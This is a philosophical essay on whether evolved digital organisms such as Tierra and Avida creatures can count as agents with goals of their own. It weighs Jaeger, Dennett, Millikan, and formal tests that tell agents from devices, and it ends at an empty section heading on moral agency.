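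Pennock's conclusion doesn't settle whether an organism made of code can be an agent, because selection can also act on things that do nothing. Engineers use evolution to improve designs, for example, and an evolved design is not an agent. In the MIT and Lund study of evolving eyes, the computer really copied and selected genomes, but the food and poison were only represented in the simulation, so when an animal "reached food", only some coordinates and a score changed.

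The comparison with the storm works better against simulated bodies than against self-copying programs. When a Tierran parasite uses its host's copying routine, the routine really runs and leaves another parasite in memory. But to show that real copying amounts to real agency, a defender of digital agents needs the further premise that agency, like copying, depends only on organisation.

### Strong and weak artificial life

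The terms used in this dispute come from a similar one about minds. SIUE's *Searle*, a set of university lecture notes, defines strong AI as the view that a machine can think just because it runs the right program. Weak AI is the view that computer models of minds are only useful tools. By analogy, strong artificial life is the view that some digital organisms are literally alive, while weak artificial life treats them as models for studying life.

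Ray held the strong view. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles quotes him as saying that the aim is "to introduce the natural form and process of life into an artificial medium". In *Narratives of Artificial Life*, Hayles thinks that this view depends largely on storytelling. Tierra itself displays bar graphs showing how many programs there are of each length. The parasites and their strategies appear when a person reads and interprets the code, and a promotional video added solid, ant-like bodies. According to Hayles, such words and pictures introduce the assumption that the creatures are purposive agents, when they only execute code.

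This is a good reason to distrust the vocabulary, but it doesn't show that the strong view is false. Hayles describes the physical events in the computer as changes in magnetic polarity, but one could also describe a bacterium's swimming as chemical reactions. A low-level description of a process leaves open whether a higher-level one is also true. Her claim that only organisms behave, while programs merely execute, assumes the point in dispute.

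Defenders of strong artificial life have their own difficulty, because whether a digital organism counts as alive depends heavily on the definition of life. In *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life*, Koh and Ling (2013) require a protective boundary, a program that can change, adaptation to the environment, self-repair or reproduction, and an energy system whose reactions do not interfere with one another. They apply this definition to computer viruses, counting the beginning and end of a virus's code as its boundary, electricity and processor cycles as its metabolism, and its separate procedures as its separate reactions. They conclude that a virus that infects a computer's boot loader (the code that loads the operating system) is as alive as a bacterium, though they do not think every digital organism is alive.

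These readings are generous, because the definition requires the boundary to protect the system from outside effects, and the last line of a file does not do this. Even if Koh and Ling are right, the virus might not be an agent. Barandiaran's protocell produces and maintains itself before it does anything that counts as acting, so something could be alive, or close to it, without agency.

### Searle's objection

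The best-known argument against strong AI, from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), concerns intentionality, which in philosophy means being about something, as a desire for chocolate is about chocolate. Searle imagined following, step by step, a program that simulates a Chinese speaker. He would produce suitable Chinese answers without understanding them, because he knows no Chinese. He would be running the program but would still lack the relevant intentionality, so he argued that running a program can never be sufficient for it.

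The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* also quotes a more general reason. Machines made of different materials can run the same program, so we cannot tell from the program alone whether a machine has the biological powers of a brain. In Searle's view, brains produce thought through these causal powers, and an artificial mind would have to duplicate them.

If Searle is right, no digital organism has beliefs or desires merely because of its code. This would rule out intentional agency based on code alone, but not minimal agency, which does not involve beliefs. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, notes that primitive actions may not require reasons or a mind, so artificial agents may be possible even if programs understand nothing. He cites Tyler Burge, who counts some single-celled organisms as agents because the whole organism coordinates what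 it does.

However, one can adapt the thought experiment to simpler agents. Suppose a woman runs Tierra by hand. She writes each creature on a strip of paper, carries out its instructions one at a time, and tosses coins to decide the mutations. The strips would evolve, since those that led her to copy them faster would become more common. Yet it seems odd to say that the room contains any agent besides the woman.

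Functionalists would disagree. They hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role, not its material, and one can extend this view to agency. On their account, the woman does the job that physics does elsewhere. She supplies the energy and follows the rules, but what is written on the strips determines which creatures spread and which exploit others. She might not even notice that a parasite had appeared. It is hard to say who is right about the room, but the example shows that evolution and agency are separate questions. Evolution clearly still happens on paper, and people who agree on that can still disagree about whether the creatures are agents.

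### Jaeger's case against algorithmic agents

Johannes Jaeger's argument does not depend on understanding or consciousness. He accepts that a bacterium is an agent and denies that any algorithm is. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, is mainly concerned with language models, but he means his conclusion to cover every purely algorithmic system, including one that controls a robot. He gives three differences between organisms and algorithms:

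- Organisms manufacture themselves and can therefore set their own goals, whereas people give algorithms both their goals and the environment they run in.
- An organism has no separation between program and matter, whereas computer designers separate software from hardware as cleanly as they can.
- Organisms live in a "large world", where most problems have no definition in advance, whereas algorithms exist in a "small world", where every problem is well defined.

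Digital organisms under endogenous selection are a useful test of this argument, because they are algorithms to which nobody has given a task.

### Self-manufacture and goals

Jaeger explains self-manufacture in terms of constraints. A constraint channels a process without being used up by it, as an enzyme speeds up a reaction and comes out unchanged. In an organism, each constraint depends on at least one other constraint and helps to produce at least one other. For instance, a cell's metabolism makes proteins and lipids. The proteins fold into working shapes only if the cell keeps its internal chemistry within narrow limits, which requires controlling what crosses its membrane. The metabolism, in turn, produces the membrane and its transport proteins.

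Philosophers call this loop organisational closure. Jaeger argues that the loop gives an organism its most basic goal, to keep the loop going, without anyone having to supply it. An organism becomes an agent when it also acts on its surroundings in ways that serve this goal. He writes that an algorithm "always acts on behalf of an agent, or it does not act at ...".

This last claim doesn't fit Tierra very well. Ray wrote no target function, and the parasites were not carrying out a task for him. He did supply the virtual computer and its rules, but these are conditions of life in Tierra rather than goals.

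The lack of self-manufacture is a more serious problem. A Tierran creature's copying routine produces its daughter's copying routine. This forms a kind of loop, but as in Avida, it sustains the lineage rather than the individual. Jaeger requires closure throughout the individual's life, and also continuity between generations.

The loop also leaves out the processor. This matters if the processor is like a ribosome, the structure that reads genetic messages and builds proteins. Cells make their own ribosomes, so digital organisms would be failing to make a central part of their own bodies. The omission doesn't count against them if the processor is more like a force of nature, such as electromagnetism, which cells don't make either. Avida's processors resemble ribosomes in that each organism has its own, which reads its genome, but they are also like laws of nature because nothing an organism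 does can damage or improve them. Lenia avoids the difficulty because one rule applies to the whole grid and no pattern has a processor of its own.

Jaeger concedes that programmers can reproduce the dynamics of self-production. John von Neumann designed a self-reproducing pattern in a cellular automaton, and other researchers have modelled closure in the lambda calculus, a formal language of functions that can take other functions as inputs. In some such systems, the operations can rewrite the program's own rules. Jaeger also cites but doesn't develop mathematical arguments, dating back to the biologist Robert Rosen, that any simulation of an organism must leave something out. He bases his case against a self-producing program mainly on its relation to the physical world.

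### Program and matter

In a cell, the enzymes that read the genome are themselves products of the genome. The genome does not specify everything about them, since a protein's final shape also depends on physical folding in the right chemical surroundings. Jaeger concludes that a cell's "software" and "hardware" continually produce each other, whereas a computer can run programs that build no part of it. He thinks an algorithm could overcome this limitation only by generating its own hardware to suit its own goals, which would require a new kind of computing and much more adaptable materials than engineers now have.

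Within Tierra's world, the creatures are their codes, as even Hayles, a critic of the strong view, observes. The string of instructions that a creature copies into its daughter also does the copying, and parasites exploit that same string. In this respect a Tierran creature unites program and body even more closely than a cell does.

No mutation in Tierra can change what an instruction does, whereas in living things a mutation in the molecules that match amino acids to the genetic code can change how the cell reads its genes. This difference comes from Tierra's design, and the rule-rewriting systems that Jaeger mentions suggest that a programmer could remove it.

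The creatures would still be separate from the actual chip. An operator could stop Tierra, move its memory to another computer and restart it there without affecting the creatures. Jaeger makes the related point that a cell must constantly do work to stay in existence, whereas an algorithm cannot spend energy to persist, and people can store, erase and reload it as often as they like.

Being storable can't rule out agency, though, because microbiologists freeze bacteria and revive them years later, and the revived bacteria are as much agents as before. The important difference is still that a Tierran creature's code doesn't decay when the creature stops working. A programmer could change this by making code decay unless the organism spends processor time repairing it. Jaeger could answer that processor time only stands in for energy, and that the computer still does all the physical work.

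Functionalists can accept that the computer does the work, because a running program is itself a physical process in which some states of the chip cause others. Software is separate from hardware only in the sense that many different chips could run it, and it still needs one of them. Jaeger suspects that people who believe in artificial agents assume that everything in nature is a computation. He objects that Alan Turing's theory of computation describes what a person does when calculating by rote, not physics in general. But a functionalist needs only the narrower claim that agency comes from the right organisation, as calculation does and rain does not.

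Jaeger's requirement also leaves unclear how much of its own hardware an agent would have to make. A woman with a pacemaker depends on a part built in a factory, but she is still an agent. Jaeger would presumably say that the rest of her body still maintains itself. If so, his requirement concerns how much of itself a system makes, and he would need to say where agency stops between the woman and the Tierran creature.

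### Small worlds and large worlds

Jaeger takes the terms "small world" and "large world" from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, a finite set of variables and rules describes everything that can happen. In a large world, information is scarce and often misleading, and an organism has to work out what is relevant before it can solve any problem. Even a bacterium does this in a simple way when it distinguishes nutrients from toxins. According to Jaeger, an algorithm never has to work out what is relevant, because it has access to its whole world and "sees" it from no particular position.

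Jaeger's description fits the program that runs Tierra, which keeps track of every creature, but not the creatures themselves. A Tierran creature finds what it needs by searching nearby memory for a matching pattern, and it can end up with the wrong one. Whether or not it is an agent, it has a location and only limited access to its surroundings.

The claim that all the problems in such a world are defined in advance is harder to answer. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) develop it through affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to an agent with goals. One of their examples is an engine block, which was made to drive a car but can also serve as a tractor's chassis, a paperweight or a tool for cracking coconuts. Nobody could list all its uses beforehand, and none of them follows logically from the others. A planning program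 could work out that the block cracks coconuts only if someone had already supplied the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable.

Roli and colleagues compare a program's possibilities to a set of LEGO bricks. The number of combinations may be unlimited, but the ways of joining the bricks are fixed. A child with adhesive tape and a cutter can join pieces in ways the rules don't cover. They argue that organisms can go beyond fixed rules in this way, while algorithms are limited to the combinations their rules allow.

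Tierra's parasites look like a counterexample. Ray did not list another creature's copying routine among the resources of his world, but a mutation made it one. Roli and colleagues could reply that this use was already implicit in the instruction set, since they allow that algorithms can find whatever their starting definitions imply. But if "implicit" covers everything that follows from the rules, then using an engine block to crack coconuts may be implicit in the laws of physics. To maintain the contrast between simulated and physical organisms, they must also claim that no complete set of rules could capture the physical world. They believe this, but it is much more controversial than the observation that nobody can list all the uses of an engine block.

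The parasite came to exploit an opportunity through a random mutation, so they could also say, correctly, that it did not discover the opportunity. But a bacterium's ability to tell food from poison also evolved through mutation and selection, and Jaeger counts it as a way of dealing with a large world. It would be inconsistent to hold a blind origin against the parasite and not the bacterium.

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman also claim that an algorithm's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, whereas an organism's actions also come from the history of its internal organisation. In a LessWrong discussion, *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, one participant objects that this "historicity" is just an obscure word for memory, which language models have plenty of. The point also applies to Avida, where an organism can respond to the same input in different ways, depending on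 what it has stored and which instruction it has reached.

Roli and colleagues have in mind an organisation that continually rebuilds itself out of its own earlier states, which is more than memory. They likewise argue that an algorithm has no affordances because it has no goals, and that it has no goals because it does not produce itself. Their argument therefore gives little independent support to Jaeger's, since much of it would also fail if self-production turned out not to be necessary for having goals.

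### Could agency have another basis?

Moreno and Etxeberria (2005), in *Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems*, also begin with self-construction, but they are more open to other kinds of agent. They argue that in the simplest organisms, the same metabolic processes build the organism and act on its environment, so the distinction between the two is purely conceptual. As some groups of organisms grew larger and came to depend on movement, they evolved a specialised system for sensing and moving. This system works separately from the metabolism, which still builds and maintains it.

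An evolved neural controller in a simulated body resembles that specialised system without the metabolism underneath. Whether this is enough for agency depends on why the metabolism matters. If it only supplies energy and repairs, a computer could take its place. If it is what gives an animal's movements a purpose, the controller can produce movements, but they have no purpose. Moreno and Etxeberria ask whether anyone can build an artificial system organised like the natural one and, separately, whether agency could rest on different organising principles. Jaeger's argument bears mostly on the first question, and a functionalist could accept much of it while remaining hopeful about the second.

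Two other biologists, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), conclude in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* that machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency of their own, and that any agency they appear to have reflects that of the people who made them. Their argument rests on the history of life, in which organisms have had to find food, avoid being eaten and synthesise their own components. Digital organisms complicate this argument because they have a history of competition and, in Tierra, of parasitism, though they have never had to synthesise their components from anything simpler.

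Researchers in artificial life disagree about whether digital organisms can be agents partly because they mean different things by "autonomy". Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, found no agreement in the field on what autonomy is, and proposed to distinguish behavioural autonomy from constitutive autonomy. Behavioural autonomy concerns what a system does, and people who study it tend to play down the differences between robots and animals. People who study constitutive autonomy, which concerns how a system constitutes itself, tend to treat those differences as absolute. Froese and his co-authors think the distinction resolves the apparent conflict, but it does so only in part, because someone who calls a digital organism an agent still has to say which kind of autonomy agency requires.

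### What further experiments could settle

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Roli and colleagues predict that every attempt at truly open-ended evolution in an algorithm will fail, and a digital world as inventive as the biosphere would be strong evidence against them. The record so far is consistent with their prediction, but also with the possibility that existing worlds are too small and the runs too short. Nobody yet knows whether it is possible to build a digital organism that makes the machinery that reads its own code and that falls apart when it stops working. Rosen's claim that every simulation of an organism is incomplete is a matter for mathematics and biology. If it is true, a living cell should be able to do something that even the best simulation of it cannot.

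Suppose researchers evolve an organism that builds and repairs its own reading machinery, decays when idle, and moves towards the resources it needs. It would very probably be an agent by Barandiaran and colleagues' 2009 definition. Jaeger would still deny that it is one, because the organism did not make the chip it runs on. Functionalists and Jaeger could agree about everything the organism does and how it does it, and disagree only about what the word "agent" should mean, so no further experiment on the organism would settle the matter.

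A concept of agency can still be better or worse for a given purpose, so the choice isn't arbitrary. A biologist who wants to know how matter first came to act for itself has good reason to include energy and materials in the concept, because they are a large part of what she is trying to explain. If she wants to know why a digital organism turned left rather than right, the answer will mention its internal state, its surroundings and perhaps what it needs in order to persist. That answer will be the same whichever computer runs the organism, so an account of agency for this purpose can leave out the hardware.

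## Whose goals an evolved organism pursues

An explanation of why a digital organism turned left may well mention its goal. "Goal" can mean what the experimenter wants, what selection favours, or what the organism's own states are directed at, and it is easy to switch between these meanings without noticing.

The climber is a hypothetical organism that lives on a grid where food gives off a signal that grows stronger towards its source. At each step, it compares the current signal with the one it stored a step earlier. If the signal has risen, it keeps going, and if not, it turns in a random direction. Some bacteria find food in much the same way. The climber's routine evolved, without anyone writing it, over thousands of generations from an ancestor that wandered at random.

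Suppose the experimenter wants organisms that can find food. She gives each organism points for the strongest signal it records in its lifetime, and the organisms with the most points leave offspring. A fault in her software makes one corner of the grid read very high, although there is no food there. Organisms that go to the corner soon take over the population. Selection now favours a high reading, which isn't what the experimenter wanted. The climber's own states aim, at most, at a stronger signal. They don't aim at points or offspring, since nothing inside the climber registers either.

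In living organisms too, what selection favours can differ from what the organism wants. Selection favoured a taste for sugar because ripe fruit helped our ancestors to survive and have children, but a man who takes a second biscuit wants the biscuit rather than more descendants. "Favours" is a figure of speech meaning that some variants leave more copies than others, which does not require anything to aim at a result.

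### Belief and desire

According to the standard theory of action, agents act for reasons, and these reasons explain what they do. In Elizabeth Anscombe's version, as Wong describes it, an action is intentional if the agent can say why she is doing it. Davidson and others added that the reasons cause the action, and that each reason consists of a belief and a desire. For example, a woman opens the fridge because she wants milk and believes, perhaps wrongly, that there is some inside. If she had the same desire but believed the milk was in the cellar, she would go downstairs instead.

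The climber can't answer Anscombe's question, but a less demanding sense of intentional agency requires only states that function as beliefs and desires, whether or not the organism can report them. The stored reading is the obvious candidate for a belief. It carries information about the surroundings, affects what the climber does next, and can be wrong if the sensor is unreliable.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) sets a stricter condition. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent observes only part of its situation.) If we interpret an internal state as a belief, the state that follows a new input must correspond to that belief updated by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of new evidence.

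Suppose that food is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and that a sensor indicates the correct side 80% of the time. If the food stays put, a perfect reasoner would be 80% confident that it was on the right after one "right" signal, and about 94% confident after two in a row. An organism that stores only the latest signal is in the same state both times, so its state can't represent both levels of confidence and doesn't qualify as a belief about food that stays put. The same state would qualify as a belief about food that jumps to a random side at every step, because earlier signals would then be irrelevant and the correct confidence would always be 80%. Whether the organism's state qualifies as a belief therefore depends on the picture of the world that we attribute to it.

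A desire is harder to find in the climber. Nothing in it represents food as something to get. Its preference for stronger signals is part of the routine that uses the reading, so there is no separate part to replace to make it want something else. Suppose a descendant evolves a counter for its stored energy. The descendant climbs towards food when the counter is low, and moves to empty ground and copies itself when the counter is high. The same signal now leads to different movements depending on what the organism needs, so the counter works somewhat like a desire.

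### The intentional stance

Dennett's approach doesn't require us to find such parts. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we use its composition and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act to get what it wants given its beliefs.

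The main rule for beliefs is to attribute to the system all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. For desires, we start with basic ones such as survival and food. False beliefs and harmful desires need a special explanation. Under these rules, we attribute to the climber a desire for food and a belief that food lies in the direction the signal has been rising. We can then predict, without reading its code, that it will keep going that way.

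Dennett argues that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way is a believer in the fullest sense. He says that whether the strategy works on something is an objective fact, though we can recognise the pattern only by using the strategy, and he does not think beliefs are fictions. He accepts that the strategy works to some extent on clams, thermostats and apple trees. We can describe an apple tree, for example, as cautious about concluding that spring has come. He also mentions an electrician who explained that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths.

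If the strategy works on lightning, some success at prediction can't be enough for having goals, and a defender of Dennett needs to say how much more is needed. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett offers one answer, the "unity condition", in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. A hungry animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different cues, and what unites this behaviour is that it tends to get food. If we leave out the goal, we miss that pattern. A thermostat has a single mechanism, and once we have described it, mentioning a goal adds nothing. The climber is much closer to the thermostat, though a descendant that followed signals, remembered places and stole from its neighbours would be closer to the animal.

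### Do human purposes come from natural selection?

Many philosophers think that the goals we attribute to a machine really belong to its makers. They say that a machine's states have *derived* intentionality, whereas human thought has *original* intentionality. Dennett rejects the contrast. One of his examples is a device that accepts quarters in an American drinks machine. Somebody takes it to Panama, where the owner of a drinks machine chooses it because it accepts a local coin of the same size, weight and material. Although nothing inside the device has changed, the state that used to mean "quarter" now means the Panamanian coin, and accepting a quarter has become a mistake.

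Dennett claims that people are just more sophisticated machines with derived goals. He imagines someone who wants to see the 25th century and builds a robot to carry her hibernating body until then. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans, because she can't wake up to help. Its goals all seem to derive from hers. In Dennett's view, we too are survival machines, which natural selection designed, in effect, to carry genes. So if the robot has no real goals because its goals are derived, we have none either.

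On this view, it matters less that the climber may have its goals because it was selected by a score. This imposed selection would have shaped the climber roughly as natural selection shaped us, so its goals could still be real. Whether the climber would be responsible for pursuing them is a separate question.

One difficulty with the comparison is that the woman with the robot has purposes to pass on, whereas natural selection has none. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) argues that Dennett establishes neither that human thoughts have only derived intentionality nor that there is no distinction between derived and non-derived intentionality. Dennett may not need either claim here. It would be enough if a process without purposes could produce beings that have them. Most people who accept evolution already believe that this is how humans came to have purposes, and endogenous selection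 in a computer is also a process without purposes.

### A test for agents and devices

Dennett doesn't give an exact measure of when the intentional stance is worth adopting. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison of stances into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs, then considers two sets of hypotheses. Some describe the system as a *device*, which maps inputs directly to outputs. Others describe it as an *agent*, which does whatever best serves a certain goal, apart from occasional errors. If the observer initially considers the two sets equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

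P(agent, given the behaviour) = M_g ÷ (M_d + M_g)

M_g is the probability of the observed outputs if the system is an agent, averaged over all the goals the observer considers. M_d is the corresponding average for devices.

Here is an invented example. The climber makes ten moves, each either towards the food or away from it, and nine of them go towards it. One hypothesis is that the climber has the goal of reaching the food and makes the right move with probability 0.9. Another is that its moves are coin flips. They give the observed sequence these probabilities:

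- Goal: 0.9^9 × 0.1 = 0.0387
- Coin flip: 0.5^10 = 0.00098

The goal does better by about 40 to 1. If these were the only two candidates, the formula would give a 97.5% probability that the climber is an agent.

But the reflex "turn up the gradient", which also works nine times out of ten, predicts exactly the same moves as the goal, because the food is at the top of the gradient. The probability of the ten moves under the reflex is therefore also 0.0387, and if we compare the goal with the reflex, the formula gives 50%. The ten moves were good evidence that the climber responds to the signal, but no evidence that it has a goal.

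The figure of 0.9 may look chosen to fit the data. Orseau and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging over all possible error rates. In this example, their method gives the goal a probability of 1/110, or about 0.009, which reduces its advantage over the coin flip to about 9 to 1. The method also gives the reflex a probability of 1/110, so the goal and the reflex remain tied.

The length of the descriptions could break the tie. In a more general version of the test, each extra bit in a device's description halves the device's starting weight, and goals can be weighted in a similar way. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The same seems true of the climber. By contrast, a neural network that plays Go well clearly counts as an agent, even if it only reacts to the current position,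 because a mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short.

Orseau, McGill and Legg tried the test on a triangle that moved around a simple maze with four coloured balloons. They compared agents whose goal was to reach one of the balloons with devices that chose each move from the previous move and the contents of the next cell. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the result favoured an agent by more than 900 to 1. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, the result still favoured an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1. The result favoured a device when the triangle ran in circles or turned whenever it met a wall. It also favoured a device when the triangle moved at random, but with a probability of only 92%, because neither description fitted well.

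These results depend on what the observer includes in the hypotheses. The devices had access only to the next cell, while the goal hypotheses used a map of the whole maze. If the balloons had given off signals that the devices could detect, a simple reflex might have explained the trip to the magenta balloon just as well. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective and reflects the observer's background knowledge. An experimenter who can change the world has more options, such as putting a wall between the climber and the food.

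### Every behaviour fits some goal

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) raise a more basic problem in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They consider attributions that combine a goal with beliefs about the environment, and they prove that for every deterministic behaviour (one where the same history of inputs always produces the same output), some attribution makes it the only optimal behaviour. We can attribute to the system the belief that it must do exactly what it does, and that any departure would permanently ruin its chances. If the climber turned left at step 12, we can say that it thought its success depended on turning left at step 12.

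We therefore can't identify agents just by asking whether their behaviour is optimal for some goal. A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), questions whether one can distinguish agents from non-agents by behaviour even in principle.

But the theorem doesn't refute Orseau and colleagues' test, because stating a goal like the one about step 12 requires listing the whole behaviour, and an observer who prefers simple goals will give such a goal almost no weight. The theorem does show how much the test relies on this preference. McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework can't determine which attributions are better or more natural, and they suspect that the answer involves limits on an organism's memory and computing power.

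### Goals relative to a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, hold that all measurements of agency depend on choices that the observer makes. They adapt Barandiaran and colleagues' definition and argue that an observer can apply it only after choosing four things, which together form a reference frame:

- where the boundary of the system lies
- which variables to use when asking what causes its actions
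- what distinguishes a meaningful goal from a trivial one
- which changes in behaviour count as adaptation

The climber illustrates several of these choices. Its boundary could include or exclude the random-number generator that picks its turns. It adapts if any response to a new signal counts as adaptation, but not if adaptation requires a change in its rule, because it follows the same rule all its life. Abel and colleagues point out that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and that a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They also cite a result from machine learning that a reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.

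An organism's goals can depend on the frame we choose, but they need not be a matter of taste. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the ground, but once we have chosen, there is a right answer. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also leave open how to choose well and suggest predictive power as one possible criterion. If some frames lead to better predictions, the choice isn't arbitrary for anyone who wants to predict. They acknowledge that their case is purely philosophical so far, without a formal definition of a frame or a proof.

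Abel and colleagues' claims about goals mostly concern systems considered as inputs and outputs. The tie between the goal and the reflex already suggested that behaviour may not be enough to identify a goal. Something else might be, such as the organism's history or the way it keeps itself in existence. Taking history into account is, as Abel and colleagues could reply, just another choice of frame, but there may be good reasons for that choice.

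### Selected functions

The philosopher Ruth Millikan, whose work Dennett draws on, defines a trait's function by its history. A trait's selected function is the past effect that explains why selection kept it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but selection kept them because they pump, so pumping is their function. Douglas, Powell and Savulescu (2013), in *Is the creation of artificial life morally significant?*, call accounts of this type dominant in biology.

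Such an account has the great advantage of explaining how an organism can make a mistake. Suppose that food in the climber's world supplies the processor time for copying, so that selection is endogenous, and somebody places a decoy on the grid that gives off the signal but contains no food. A climber that goes to the decoy has made a mistake, even though its routine ran as usual, because the routine spread by leading the climber's ancestors to food. If we looked only at behaviour, we could equally say that the climber had succeeded in finding the strongest signal.

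The answer is different if the experimenter awards points for the signal itself. In that case, the routine spread only because it reached strong signals, so going to the decoy is not a mistake. Two climbers with identical code could therefore have different functions.

Complete ancestry records show which Avida organism in a lineage first performed the logic operation EQU. That organism received the full reward, but on Millikan's account its ability to perform EQU had no selected function yet, since none of its ancestors had benefited from doing so. Only its descendants could have the ability *because* it had benefited their ancestors.

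Having a function is also different from having a goal, since a heart has a function but doesn't aim at anything. The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha argues in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) that it makes sense to treat a whole organism as an agent with a goal only if it has *unity of purpose*, meaning that its evolved traits work together towards a single overall goal. He is more sceptical of treating natural selection itself as an agent, as people do when they talk about Mother Nature.

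Unity of purpose can break down within an organism. For example, some stretches of DNA spread by inserting extra copies of themselves into the genome, even when this harms the organism. An Avida organism copies its genome as a whole, so its instructions normally spread or disappear together, and this kind of conflict has little opportunity to arise. In Tierra, a parasite fails Okasha's test once a hyper-parasite has taken over its processor, because the processor then copies a different creature.

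The climber passes the test if its sensing, moving and copying all contribute to leaving offspring. But an oak tree would probably pass too. Passing the test is a reason to treat an organism *as if* it had a goal, though it doesn't show that any of the organism's internal states is directed at one.

### A copy without a history

Suppose someone prints out the code of an evolved climber and types it by hand into a new world. The typed climber behaves exactly like the original, but it has no ancestors, and selection has never acted on it. Philosophers usually have to invent fantastic cases to make this point. Douglas and colleagues, for example, discuss a "swamp person" who is just like an ordinary person but arose by chance from the primordial soup. With a digital organism, people can easily create a real case by retyping its code.

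If functions require a history of selection, the typed climber's routine has no function, and the climber makes no mistake when it follows a decoy. This is hard to believe, because the evolved original runs the same code and does make a mistake when it follows one.

A defender of selected functions could reply that the typed climber inherits its history through the printout, since digital organisms always reproduce by copying instructions. Douglas and colleagues consider a similar case, a bacterium that the J. Craig Venter Institute created in 2010 with a synthetic genome. The genome closely followed a natural one, so its information came from that genome, but Douglas and colleagues deny that it belonged to a continuous process of genetic transmission. Even if a printout does count as inheritance, a random program generator could produce the same code by luck. The example only has to be possible,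 so it doesn't matter that the odds are worse than 1 in 10^70 for a program as long as Avida's ancestor.

The typist's intentions might instead determine the climber's function, as a manufacturer's intentions determine a calculator's. Douglas, Powell and Savulescu challenge this view by imagining a scientist who builds an artificial chimpanzee from scratch, solely for medical experiments. They doubt we would say the chimpanzee was functioning well because it was docile and a good model for human diseases. Similarly, if the typist only wanted something pretty to move around her screen, it would be odd to conclude that the climber's goal was to look pretty.

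The remaining option is to accept that the typed climber has no functions until its descendants have gone through selection. This is consistent, and the history of selection explains why such an intricate routine exists, which the code alone cannot. But if we put the two climbers on the same grid, we could not tell from their code or behaviour which of them has the function. An organism's selected functions therefore do not seem to determine what its own states aim at now.

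### Functions that come from a score

Millikan's definition doesn't require the selection to be natural, so an experimenter's score can also give a trait a function. It is less clear whether such a function is the organism's own. Douglas and colleagues face the same problem with genetically modified organisms. They suggest that such an organism's functions might depend on the purposes of the people who made or use it, on the traits that natural selection favoured in its last fully evolved ancestor, or on a mixture of the two. A digital population that has been under imposed selection from the beginning has no such ancestor, so its functions come entirely from what the experimenter rewarded. Those functions may still differ from what she wanted, as in the world with the faulty corner, where going to the corner becomes a selected function.

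We could try to decide whose function it is by asking who benefits. If functioning well is good for an organism, then the climber itself benefits from functioning well, whoever set up the score. Douglas and colleagues examine this idea as part of an argument about moral status. The argument combines the historical account of functions with the claims that organisms have an interest in functioning well and that this interest gives others moral reasons to protect it. Together, the three claims imply that we have moral reasons not to harm bacteria, which few people would accept.

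The argument still fails if it is limited to conscious beings. Douglas and colleagues think that producing hostility towards outsiders is plausibly one evolved function of the human brain, but we have no moral reason to protect people's xenophobia. They also doubt that learning someone was a swamp person would change our view of her interests. They conclude that moral status depends on what a being is like now, especially its mental capacities, and not on its origin.

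They leave open whether history determines the functions of simple organisms. But if selection can favour a trait without making it good for the organism, we can't infer from the climber's functions that anything matters to it. This is true whether selection is endogenous or based on a score.

### Goals that come from self-maintenance

The rival account, which underlies Barandiaran and colleagues' third condition for agency, bases a system's goals on what it needs now to keep itself going. On this account, the typed climber and the original have the same goals from the start, provided they live in the same kind of world. Those goals depend greatly on the kind of world, as the table shows. In the first world, a climber's code decays unless the climber spends energy repairing it, and food supplies the energy for both repair and copying. In the second, the code never decays and the experimenter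 awards points for strong signals.

| Climber | Selected function of the routine | Goal based on self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved, in the world with decay | To reach food | To reach food |
| Typed copy, in the world with decay | None yet | To reach food |
| Evolved, in the world with points | To reach strong signals | None |
| Typed copy, in the world with points | None yet | None |

Self-maintenance seems to better explain whose goals an organism pursues in the world with decay, because the climber needs food regardless of what its ancestors did or whether anybody wants it to find any. In the world with points, the climber's states still steer it towards strong signals, but the climber is no worse off if it fails to reach them.

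However, the account has trouble with broken parts. Suppose a climber in the world with decay is born with a broken sensor. On the historical account, the sensor fails to perform its function. If functions depend on what a part contributes now, the sensor has no function to fail at, because it contributes nothing. A defender can reasonably say that the failure belongs to the whole organism, which needs food and isn't getting any. But a biologist or a programmer would want to know which part is at fault, and this answer doesn't identify it.

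Selection and self-maintenance can also conflict, as when a honeybee dies from stinging in defence of its hive. If a climber has enough energy to repair its own code or copy itself, but not both, selection will often favour copying. The climber's own states may not aim at either survival or reproduction. If it starts copying whenever its energy counter passes a certain number, it isn't weighing its survival against its offspring. If it instead checked its code for damage and delayed copying until it had made the repairs, its own survival would be one of the things guiding it.

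## What moral agency requires beyond agency

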